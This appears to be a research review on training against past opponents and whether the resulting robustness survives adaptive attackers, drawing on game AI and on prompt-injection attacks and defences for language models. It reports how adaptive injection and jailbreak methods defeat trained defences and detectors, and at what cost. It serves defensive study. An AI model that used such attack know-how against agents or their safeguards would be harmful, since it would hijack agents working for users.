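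All three studies are also compatible with the idea that games against easy opponents take time away from more useful practice. In Big 2, the agent that trained with old checkpoints did slightly worse in every test. It trained for only 320,000 games, so it had little time to spare for easy ones. The Exploding Kittens agents played about four times as many games. For those with the floor, practice against weak players hurt their results against strong players in the playoff, but it seems to have helped against weak outsiders.

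The checkpoints in Big 2 all came from one run. They increased the number of opponents, but they may not have added many new ways of playing. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a varied pool could do.

These experiments tested agents against ready-made opponents, most of them weaker than the agents, and none included an attacker trained to beat the finished agent. The Go experiments show that a program can do very well on such a test and still be easy to exploit.

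### More opponents of the same kind

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, did train such attackers. Gleave and colleagues had earlier found that an agent could learn to resist one attacker while staying vulnerable to the next. Czempin and Gleave suspected that the agent had seen too few kinds of attacker, so they trained each agent against a population of attackers.

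The opponents in a population all had the same design and goal, and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. The opponents and the agent took turns training, the opponents against a frozen copy of the agent and the agent against frozen copies of all the opponents. The team then froze the agent permanently and trained new attackers against it.

The experiment used a version of the laser-tag game in which a player loses a point for being hit. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to get ahead of agents trained by ordinary self-play for 25 million steps, and almost twice as many to get ahead of agents trained with 80 opponents. The results were noisy, but attackers generally took longer to beat agents trained with larger populations of opponents, and each increase in population size helped less than the one before.

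This robustness took much more training, because each opponent trained for as many steps as the agent did. A population of 80 therefore required 81 times as many training steps as the agent alone. Attackers that kept training still got ahead on average, so the defence delayed them rather than stopping them. But the attackers' average results against self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps, so after long training the self-play agents looked more robust than the others. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the attackers' training became unstable. Self-play agents also varied widely, and some were hard to beat even without any defence.

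The results were different in the second game, Simple Push, where one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out by watching. Training against two opponents was enough to make the agent much more robust, and training against 16 did no better. Czempin and Gleave think this is because the game has only a handful of broad strategies, while laser tag allows many variations. Their explanation fits the theoretical result that a pool must be large enough to cover the strategies at a given level of strength.

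If that is right, adding opponents helps only when they bring strategies that the pool doesn't already have. When opponents differ only in random seed, whether they learn different strategies is left to chance. Czempin and Gleave ask whether fewer opponents would be enough if each were trained to be as different as possible from the others, but they did not test this.

### A larger collection of attacks on language models

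Researchers can test the effect of differences between opponents more directly with language models, because they can sort attacks by technique. A collection of successful attacks from an attacker in training is also a record of its past versions. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker that succeeds more often produces better training material.

Two published attack methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, were tested against two small models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The gap was much smaller on Llama-8B, where PISmith produced 1,783 injections and RL-Hammer produced 1,671.

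The team then trained defenders on each collection, some by reinforcement learning and others by imitation. In reinforcement learning, the defender earned a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one. In imitation, it learned to act under attack as the original model had acted when there was no attack. The team tested the defenders on 40 new tasks with three attack methods not used in training, two of which revise each attack in response to the target's behaviour. The table shows the success rate of whichever method did best. The last column is for defenders trained on injections from the team's own attacker, PIPETTE-Red. Its collection was the largest of the three, with 8,299 injections on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama.

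| Model | Training method | RL-Hammer's attacks (%) | PISmith's attacks (%) | PIPETTE-Red's attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 47.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-8B | Reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama-8B | Imitation | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four cases, but only one difference is large, at 19 successful attacks on 40 tasks (47.5%) versus 11 (27.5%). The other three comparisons differ by only one or two tasks. It is safer to conclude that PISmith's extra attacks brought no visible benefit than that they did harm. The rates are also higher than they would be on ordinary tasks. The team chose these 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an undefended Qwen3-4B, as Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team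 may be finding the same prompt injection*.

The largest collection gave the strongest defence every time, so size alone can't be the problem. He et al. attribute the difference partly to variety. Once an attacker finds a technique that works, it can keep collecting reward by reusing it across tasks. RL-Hammer and PISmith both have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, which an attacker can produce without changing its technique.

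PIPETTE-Red measures variety by technique instead. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the target, and the system condenses these descriptions into a dictionary of recurring techniques. A grader then scores from 0 to 1 how fully the dictionary explains a new attack. If E is this score, the attacker earns an additional reward of

s × (1 − E),

where s is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. A successful attack that uses a familiar technique earns almost nothing extra, and one that the dictionary can't explain earns the full amount. The system updates the dictionary as training goes on but keeps the old entries. Otherwise the attacker could return to a technique that had dropped out and be rewarded for it again, much as the robots in the previous section kept returning to old strategies.

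He and colleagues also tested how well each dictionary prepared a defender for one family of unfamiliar attacks. With the dictionary built from RL-Hammer's attacks on Qwen, the score levelled off at about 0.2. With PISmith's, it stopped improving early in training, and with PIPETTE-Red's it reached about 0.6. The ranking fits the explanation, but nobody has compared the grader's scores with human judgements. The dictionaries also differed in size and in how the attackers sampled their attempts, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of variety.

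To test whether the make-up of the opponent pool matters, an experiment has to change the variety of attacks while keeping their number the same. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a study of jailbreaks that did this and found that models trained on a wider range of techniques were more robust to unfamiliar attacks. It also cites a prompt-injection experiment in which adding training attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

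A search can succeed more often yet find fewer distinct weaknesses. In another comparison that Damianakis and Psounis report, a search that kept exploiting what already worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct weaknesses, while one that only explored succeeded 40% of the time and found 81.

In He and colleagues' results, the training method mattered as well as the make-up of the collection. With PISmith's attacks on Qwen, switching from reinforcement learning to imitation cut the worst attack success rate from 47.5% to 12.5%, a larger change than any switch between collections produced. But Llama trained by imitation on PISmith's attacks finished only 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40% before training, so some of its robustness may have come from doing less overall.

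The complete PIPETTE system avoids most of this loss. It also trains the defender to check whether each planned action serves the user's request, and gives it feedback on individual words as well as on the final outcome. After this training, Qwen3-4B finished 65% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before. The team also tested the full system against the two attack methods that revise their attempts, allowing about 250 tries per task. The defence cut the share of tasks that the more successful method broke into from 17.5% to 2.5% on Llama-8B, from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B. These gains reflect both the more varied attacks and the better training method.

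### How attackers lose variety

A defender that keeps learning doesn't always force the attacker to vary its methods. It did with Self-RedTeam, but not in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, where Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft first trained an attacker alone and then updated attacker and defender in turn. The defenders became about as safe as those from rival methods and remained useful, but the variety of attacks collapsed during training. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that this may leave the defender less robust to unfamiliar attacks. Two recent techniques for preventing this kind of collapse did not solve the problem.

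The learning algorithm may be part of the reason. Bullwinkel and colleagues used GRPO, as RL-Hammer and PISmith do, whereas Self-RedTeam uses a different algorithm. In GRPO, the attacker writes a group of attempts at the same goal, and each attempt gets the score

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is its reward and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If one technique works and the rest fail, the attacker moves towards that technique. Once every attempt in the group earns the same reward, all the scores are zero, and nothing pushes the attacker to try something else. A learning defender can break the deadlock by starting to resist, but the attacker may then need only a small variation to succeed again.

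One remedy is to train the attacker against several defenders, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, so that no single technique is likely to work on all of them. PIPETTE-Red instead trains against a single frozen model, and the variety in its attacks comes from the additional reward.

Both approaches depend on what counts as a different attack. In a dictionary based on verbal descriptions, all the ring attacks from the nine-round Go experiment might well share a single entry, even though defenders that had learned to stop some of them still lost to others. A pool can therefore look varied to its designers but lack the variations that the learner needs to practise against.

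## Whether the gains survive an attacker who adapts to the finished system

Training ends before most attackers begin, however varied the opponent pool is. The released model's weights stay fixed until the next update, and in the meantime anyone with access can try attacks on it, see which ones work and adjust the rest. Some researchers consider a defence broken once an adaptive attacker gets through, while others consider it successful if the attack required enough resources.

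### Why stored attacks understate the risk

Developers often test a new model on stored attacks, typically ones that worked on an earlier model. Suppose only three attacks exist, and a developer trains the new model on attack A, the one that worked best against the old model.

| Attack | Success against the old model (%) | Success against the new model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5 |
| B | 70 | 60 |
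| C | 40 | 40 |

A test that uses only A shows the success rate falling from 90% to 5%. But an attacker who tries all three on the new model will switch to B and succeed 60% of the time. The training did help, though by 30 points and not by 85. If s(a, D) is the success rate of attack a against defence D, and a₀ is the stored attack, then

s(a₀, D) ≤ max over a of s(a, D).

The stored test measures the left side, and an adaptive attacker tries to reach the right.

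The left side can fall even without training. Developers store an attack because it worked on the old model, but that success may depend partly on quirks the new model doesn't share, as it did for many of GPT-Red's attacks.

### Image classifiers trained against frozen networks

Researchers met this problem earlier in image recognition. An attacker can make a neural network misclassify a picture by changing each pixel slightly, even though the picture looks much the same to a person. Adversarial training adds such pictures to the training data. A quick way to make them is to use the network's weights to calculate which small change to each pixel should increase the network's error most.

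Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that a network could do well in this training without becoming robust, by changing so that the calculation produced poor attacks. After such training, a network called Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of test images under the attack it had trained on, and 64.8% when the attacker changed the pixels slightly at random before doing the same calculation.

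To fix this, they took some of the training attacks from other networks with frozen weights, so the learner couldn't weaken those attacks by changing itself. The team then tested the finished networks with attacks made on three further networks not used in training. The last column gives the error rate under whichever of these attacks worked best.

| Network | Source of training attacks | Error on ordinary images (%) | Error under the worst transferred attack (%) |
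|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | None | 22.0 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3 | Itself | 22.0 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3 | Itself and two frozen networks | 23.6 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3 | Itself and three frozen networks | 24.2 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | None | 19.6 | 44.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself | 19.8 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself and two frozen networks | 20.2 | 27.0 |

The gains carried over to attacks generated using unfamiliar networks. A third frozen network added little, and Tramèr and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to separating the attacks from the learner. This is compatible with the GPT-Red experiments, in which learning attackers produced more robust defenders than frozen ones did, because the attack that Inception v3 made on itself was a fixed calculation whose results the learner could spoil.

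The gains did not hold against attackers who could read the finished network's weights. Attacks with a random first step, or with more than one step, fooled the ensemble-trained networks about as often as they fooled the network trained only on its own attacks. The paper also gives a theoretical guarantee against future attackers, but only those that are not "much stronger" on average than the attackers used in training. An attacker who adapts to the finished network may well be much stronger than those.

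In the first round of a 2017 contest, attackers could not query the defences, and the team's Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. The team then published the network, so attackers could target it directly. The eventual winner, a different defence, also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy added random changes to the published network's input and stayed above 53% against every attack submitted.

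Later work on images has made limited progress against unforeseen attacks. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tried new kinds of distortion on existing defences and found little robustness. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) still describes the gains from several approaches, including training on many kinds of attack at once, as limited. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports results for ADBM, which cleans up an image before a network classifies it. Its developers had tuned it against one mathematical type of small change. Against two other types, its accuracy was 49.6% and 63.3% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes.

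Robustness to new attacks also depends on choices other than the attacks used in training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 1,440 ways of adapting existing image networks, testing each on types of image change it had not been trained on. Convolutional networks first trained on large labelled datasets often did best.

### Published defences for language models

Developers of language-model defences have often reported that stored or generic attacks almost never succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of these defences again. For each, they chose the method they thought most likely to work, adapted it to the defence and gave it ample computation. The methods included reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition among human attackers. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

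Three of the 12 defenses trained a model on attacks. Attacks on one of these, MetaSecAlign, reportedly succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed benchmark, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, failed in every case tested. Detectors, which screen text for signs of an attack, did little better. Attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard.

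Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise. They point out that in image recognition, lasting robustness has come only from optimising new attacks against the learner throughout training, and only for the type of attack optimised. Methods that train against a learning attacker might therefore still work, and AdvGame's results against PAIR and TAP are some evidence that they do. But DataSentinel, one of the 12 defences that failed, is evidence against them. Its developers had trained the detector in a contest with a simulated adaptive attacker, and Nasr and colleagues still got past it every time.

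The team's success rates don't show which defence is best, because the team used different tests and attack methods for different defences. The rates also don't show how much harder each defence made the attack, a question the team deliberately set aside.

### Gemini and the attacks on its predecessor

Google DeepMind tested the effect of training on a predecessor's attacks more directly. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used automated attacks to generate thousands of successful injections. The injections tried to make the model send out a user's private information. The company then trained Gemini 2.5 on them, together with examples of the correct response.

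Stored injections that an attacker had optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% against Gemini 2.5. The team then let three attack methods adapt to Gemini 2.5. TAP and Actor-Critic write readable text, while Beam Search adds random strings. Training had covered attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table gives the success rate of each method's best injection on new conversations, and how many queries to the model the method used to find it.

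| Tool | Attack | Success, Gemini 2.0 (%) | Success, Gemini 2.5 (%) | Queries, 2.0 | Queries, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 2,700 | 2,160 |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 540 | 1,560 |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 12,519 | 12,519 |
| Calendar | TAP | 100 | 94.6 | 4,320 | 2,160 |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8 | 59.6 | 16,740 | 12,480 |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6 | 0 | 125,188 | None found |

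Much of the gain survived adaptation, since the average attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points. But an attacker can choose the most effective method, and with the calendar tool that method still worked almost every time, while TAP needed only half as many queries as before. The tests also used the same three methods that produced the training attacks, and Shi and colleagues say that protection against unknown methods can't be quantified. They suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability partly offset the training, because a model that follows instructions better can be easier to attack.

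Adding a simple warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, cut TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0. But such a warning could block users who do want to share private information, and the team thinks it may work less well against more complex attacks.

### Detectors and limits on what data may control

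A developer can also restrict what untrusted text can cause, whether or not the model recognises an attack. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared such restrictions with detectors. Their attacker uses a language model to revise each injection over six rounds. It sees only how often its attempts succeed and isn't told which defence is in place.

On agents that ran GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every attack in the fixed set but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. The share of attacks that got through rose from 7.2% to 15.4% for ProtectAI, another detector, and from 12.6% to 33.4% for DataFilter, a language model trained to remove injections. With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time.

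Defences that restrict what the agent can do held up better. Progent derives rules from the user's request about which tools the agent may use, and the adaptive attack succeeded against it 7.7% of the time. Against DRIFT, which combines a planned course of action with a model that looks for suspicious instructions, the success rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. CaMeL and ROPE track where information came from. ROPE blocks a payment if the account number came from an outside document rather than the user. Ma and colleagues argue that rewording an injection can't defeat a correctly specified rule of this kind, whereas a detector has to recognise every new wording.

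The argument is sound for attacks that the rules cover, but the experiment is a weaker test than the one Nasr and colleagues ran, partly because it allows only six rounds. For Progent and DRIFT, the team also tuned the injections against a cheaper version of the defence than the one it finally tested, so an attacker who could practise on the real version might do better.

Restrictions can also stop an agent from doing its job. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed more than any other defence. Progent lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points on the main benchmark. On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, it lowered completion from 46.7% and 36.7% to below 7% for the two models tested. ROPE kept most of the agents' usefulness, though several of the researchers who built it also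 built AutoDojo.

The conflict is greatest when a user asks an agent to do whatever a document requires. The user then wants the agent to follow outside text, so a rule that prevents this will also block some legitimate work. Attacks against PIGuard succeeded 54.2% of the time on such tasks, compared with 17.3% when the request spelled out every detail, though there were only 24 attack cases of the first kind.

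### Measuring the attacker's effort

Defenders of adversarial training can reply that these tests are too strict. In computer security, a system's work factor is the effort needed to break it, and a good system makes that effort too great for realistic attackers. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that developers should judge language models in the same way. A model that breaks on the first attempt and one that breaks on the tenth both fail a ten-attempt test, although the second is much harder to attack.

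They propose drawing a curve of success against effort:

1. Choose a set of test cases, an attack method and a maximum number of attempts.
2. Run the attack on each case until it succeeds or runs out of attempts, and record the computation used.
3. For each number of attempts λ, calculate R(λ), the share of cases in which the attack has succeeded by then, and C(λ), the average computation spent per case.
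4. Plot R(λ) against C(λ).

If the curve rises later, the attack needs more computation to succeed. One summary of the curve is the amount of computation at which the attack first succeeds in half the cases.

If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the number of attempts needed to succeed in a share τ of cases is

N = ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs 69 attempts to succeed in half the cases. At 0.1%, the attacker needs about 693, so a defence that cuts the success rate per attempt tenfold requires about ten times as many attempts. But if the successes are concentrated in a few weak cases, no number of attempts will reach half. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) recommends estimating how many attempts a target success rate requires, because attackers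 with similar success on the first attempt can need very different numbers.

AutoDojo's results against PIGuard give three points on such a curve. The success rate was 26% after two rounds of revision, 28% after six and 30.8% after twelve, so six times as many rounds gained the attacker less than five percentage points. Most of the attacks that PIGuard missed took few revisions to find, and most of the others still failed after this attacker's twelve rounds. PIGuard therefore did not make attacks in general take much more effort.

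### The cheapest attack sets the price

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training by reinforcement learning. They attacked both models with PAIR, GCG and JailBroken, which applies ready-made templates. The table shows each attack's success rate within ten attempts and the computation, in trillions of arithmetic operations, needed to succeed in half the cases.

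| Attack | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Computation before | Computation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36 | 67 | Never reached half | 189.0 |
| PAIR | 98 | 75 | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| JailBroken | 86 | 83 | 21.2 | 24.5 |

The extra training made PAIR 43% more expensive. But an attacker who wants to succeed in half the cases would use the templates, which became only 16% more expensive. GCG became cheaper but remained the most expensive of the three. The cost of an attack can also vary about fivefold with the kind of harmful request, so an average over requests overstates the cost for an attacker who wants one of the easy kinds.

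Further training can also reduce the computation an attack needs. Another model in the study, Tulu 3, went through three stages of training after its base version. PAIR never reached a 50% success rate after the first stage, but it did after the second, and it needed slightly less computation to do so after the third.

A fair comparison of the effort attacks require needs the same consistency as a comparison of success rates, and the attacker must have the same access in both tests. Computation is a poor measure for comparing models of different sizes, because a larger model uses more of it for every reply, however easy it is to attack. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) recommends recording the number of queries, the time and the computation, and separating the resources needed to find an attack from those needed to use it. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead gives less credit to successes that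 took more queries. This produces a single score, but a low one can mean either that attacks rarely work or that they take many queries.

Giving every attack the same budget can understate how strong some of them are. Ma and colleagues first gave every attack in their comparison as many trials as AutoDojo used. They then trained RL-Hammer and PISmith for as long as those attacks' developers had intended, and both improved against nearly every defence.

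### What a failed attack shows

Any measurement of how hard a system is to exploit depends on which attacks people tried, and a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability. Timbers and colleagues checked how close this bound is to the true value in Leduc poker and liar's dice, two games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Their neural-network attackers found between 86 and 97% of it.

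In a larger poker game, which attacker did better depended on the victim. Against a player that always calls, the trained attacker won 69% of what was possible, while a method built on poker knowledge won 99%. Against a player that moves at random, the trained attacker won 99% and the poker method 65%. Using several kinds of attacker and keeping the best result gives a tighter bound on how much a victim can lose.

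The bound can be useless in a large game. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess program and saved versions of it along the way. Their attacker learned to beat an early version but none of the later ones, probably because it never won a game against them and so had nothing to learn from. The finished program was still far from unbeatable, since it could not beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess program.

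Adaptive attacks on language models fail for similar reasons. In eight of 24 comparisons on Gemini 2.0, attacks optimised against an undefended model did better than attacks optimised against the defence. Shi and colleagues think some defences give an attacker misleading feedback without making the model safer. Ma and colleagues found that telling their attacker why its injections had failed reduced its success against PIGuard from 28% to 23.4%, although it could have ignored the information. A fair test should therefore include stored attacks as well as adaptive ones, and count whichever works best.

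In Go, Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that learned to beat a strong program at every level of search, but took much longer to learn when the program searched more. The attacker won by exploiting how computer Go scores dead stones, and people would have counted the game as a loss for the attacker. The extra learning time therefore measures only how much harder it became to exploit that scoring rule.

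### Whether a higher price is enough

Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on being impractical to break, as modern encryption does, since breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. But they would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day. Shi and colleagues estimate that a highly successful injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to create, so it would still cost less than $1,000 after a hundredfold increase.

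Whether $1,000 deters anyone depends on how often the attacker can reuse the result. If finding an attack costs F, each use costs m and it works on n targets, the cost per target is

F / n + m.

If F is $1,000, attacking one target costs at least $1,000, but attacking 10,000 costs ten cents plus m per target. Reuse is realistic for prompt injections, because Google DeepMind's tests required a single injection to work across many conversations. Attackers can sometimes also reduce F by developing an attack on one model and using it on another. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG attacks prepared on a different open model succeeded against Qwen3-8B in 15% of cases.

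Forcing an attacker to make more attempts also has other benefits. It gives a company more chances to notice the attacker and block the account, though Shi and colleagues left such monitoring out of their tests. It can also give the company time to respond. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) includes this response time in its definition of robustness for image classifiers, which allows a higher error rate for a fixed period after a new attack appears and then requires the developer to bring it down again.

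Training a model only on a new attack can undo its protection against older ones. Dai and colleagues reduce this effect by penalising the network when an attack moves its outputs far from those for the unaltered image. The penalty raised accuracy under the worst of three kinds of attack by 5.48%. If a developer can repair a model quickly without reopening old weaknesses, new attacks need to be difficult only until the next update. If someone downloads the weights and never updates them, the first successful attack will keep working on that copy.

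## Whether human opponents differ from any past version

Most of the opponents described so far have been programs. People learn a game from other people, bring habits from elsewhere, and can tell each other about any weakness they find. How much this matters depends on what they are trying to do. Ordinary players want to win the game they are playing, but someone looking for a weakness will accept hundreds of defeats to find one. A program that nobody can beat head to head can still do badly with partners, or with rivals who can also gain by cooperating.

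### Ordinary players

The largest test against the public involved OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 program that played 20% of its training games against past versions of itself. In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. OpenAI Five controlled a whole team and learned from about 45,000 years of simulated play, none of it against people. It played with only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and its developers scripted some choices, such as the order in which characters buy items.

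The best human players could still beat OpenAI Five in 2018. That August it won two of three games against a team made up mostly of current or former professionals, losing the third after the audience chose its heroes to put it at a disadvantage (OpenAI, 2018). Later that year it lost its matches at The International, the game's main championship. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, two games to none. OpenAI (2019) attributes the improvement to eight times as much training computation. If that is right, more self-play closed the gap to the best human players without any human games to learn from.

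OpenAI then let anyone play against the program for four days, to find out whether unusual play could beat it consistently. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them. The 99.4% counts a game as a win if the human players abandoned it, which happened in 3,140 games. OpenAI Five won 99.0% of the remaining games.

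The 42 human wins came from only 29 teams. These teams won only 24% of their games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. One team had ten of the 42 wins, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019).

According to the esports news site ONE Esports, that team won by avoiding fights with the program's heroes and attacking buildings in parts of the map the program had left open. Its players used invisibility to escape, and they bought items that damage buildings because the program was slow to defend its main building. Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles. Games between copies that both tended to fight may have given it little practice against a team that avoided fights, much as KataGo's copies rarely fought over rings.

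Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that players had catalogued the program's weaknesses but found none of the easy exploits that work on hand-written bots. But they had only four days to search, and most of the teams were probably trying to win rather than looking for exploits.

People were also far from the strongest opponents that OpenAI Five faced. It beat almost everyone who played it, but it lost over 98% of its games to a second program, which OpenAI trained from scratch with the final version of the same method and about a fifth of the computation.

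Other self-play programs have done well against people. A recent program for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, became superhuman through self-play without human data, whereas AlphaStar began by imitating human games.

### Cars that learned among copies of themselves

Drivers are ordinary opponents in a looser sense, since they compete for road space but all want to avoid a crash. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving program for 1.6 billion kilometres in the Gigaflow simulator, without any human driving data. One neural network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 at a time.

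The copies drove differently because the simulator gave each one its own reward settings, such as the penalty for running a red light, and hid those settings from the others. Some drove cautiously, and a few would drive against the traffic. The network therefore had to handle a wide range of driving styles, even though every other driver was a copy of itself.

The program beat the previous best system on each of three public benchmarks, and each of those systems specialized in its own benchmark. Two of the benchmarks, nuPlan and Waymax, take their scenarios from recordings of real traffic. The program had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and the team judged that it caused only five, all of which it could have avoided.

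People did not control the other cars in these tests, although Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the tests as being among human drivers. In nuPlan, the other cars followed the centre of the lane and adjusted their speed by a simple rule. In Waymax, they followed paths that human drivers had taken, but a similar rule set their speed. The results show that the program can handle real road layouts and traffic situations, and rule-based drivers it had not trained with, but they are weaker evidence of how it would handle people.

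The team also reports that the program drove 3 million kilometres between incidents on average, in simulations where every driver was a copy of the program with settings chosen for safety. People in the United States drive about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the program's figure measures how well the copies drive together.

Later work suggests that the distinction matters. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained drivers by ordinary self-play, without Gigaflow's variety of styles. The drivers almost never caused a collision in traffic made up of their own kind. They caused about ten times as many among rule-based cars, and that rate did not fall steadily over 100 billion steps of training.

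They caused the most collisions when the other cars replayed recorded human driving. On a set of difficult scenarios, their overall score fell from 59 out of 100 among their own kind to 37 among the recorded cars. Some of this drop must be because the recorded traffic is harder for any driver, since a rule-based planner's score also fell, from 29 to 21. A recorded car also can't brake in response to another car, so a driver that expects others to give way will hit it more often than it would hit a car driven by a person.

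Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's varied styles with narrowing the gap, but they did not test the Gigaflow program itself. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes programs built on the same ideas and trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the developers eventually hope to use them on real roads. These programs learned a range of driving styles but fell short of Gigaflow's benchmark results, partly because they relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate.

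### People who search for a weakness

The Dota team with ten wins had found a weakness and kept using it. Some people do the same to language models for prize money. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people tried to plant instructions in the emails, files and web pages that 13 models were reading. An attack had to make the model take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, not reveal this in its reply to the user. Participants could see the whole conversation beforehand, which a real attacker usually can't.

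They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Across all models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, two smaller Claude models.

For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked. But some scenarios were much harder than others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly across the scenarios, and every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have succeeded in about 30.

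Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks carry over between models by running 2,679 successful ones against all 13 models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

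This resembles the nested host ranges of the gene-for-gene model, in which a parasite that can infect the best-defended host can also infect the others. It suggests that robustness to human attackers is closer to a single scale than to a cycle, so resisting attacks that beat a strong model should help against many others. The evidence is limited because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model to use on another, which would exaggerate how well attacks carry over, and because 44 is a small number. The models also differ in more than overall robustness. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most and least robust overall, were both more vulnerable when operating a computer screen than when calling software tools, while most of the others were not.

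A few people found the most general weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked on several models and in several scenarios. The largest group worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Four of the five groups, including the largest, each came from a single participant. In both this competition and the Dota matches, a test with a few dozen people could easily have missed the most effective opponent.

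None of this shows that human attackers are stronger than programs trained to attack. In OpenAI's comparison, described earlier, GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than people did. But people can use attacks that programs discover, as the expert did when repeating the ring attack on Go programs by hand.

The competition also can't show how much training against past attackers helps, because the 13 models differ in many other ways. Meta trained SecAlign-70B specifically to resist injections, but it was not among the most robust models. It belonged to the group with downloadable weights, which were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models.

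Stored attacks from the competition succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. People had developed some of these attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro but none on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, so the comparison probably overstates the improvement.

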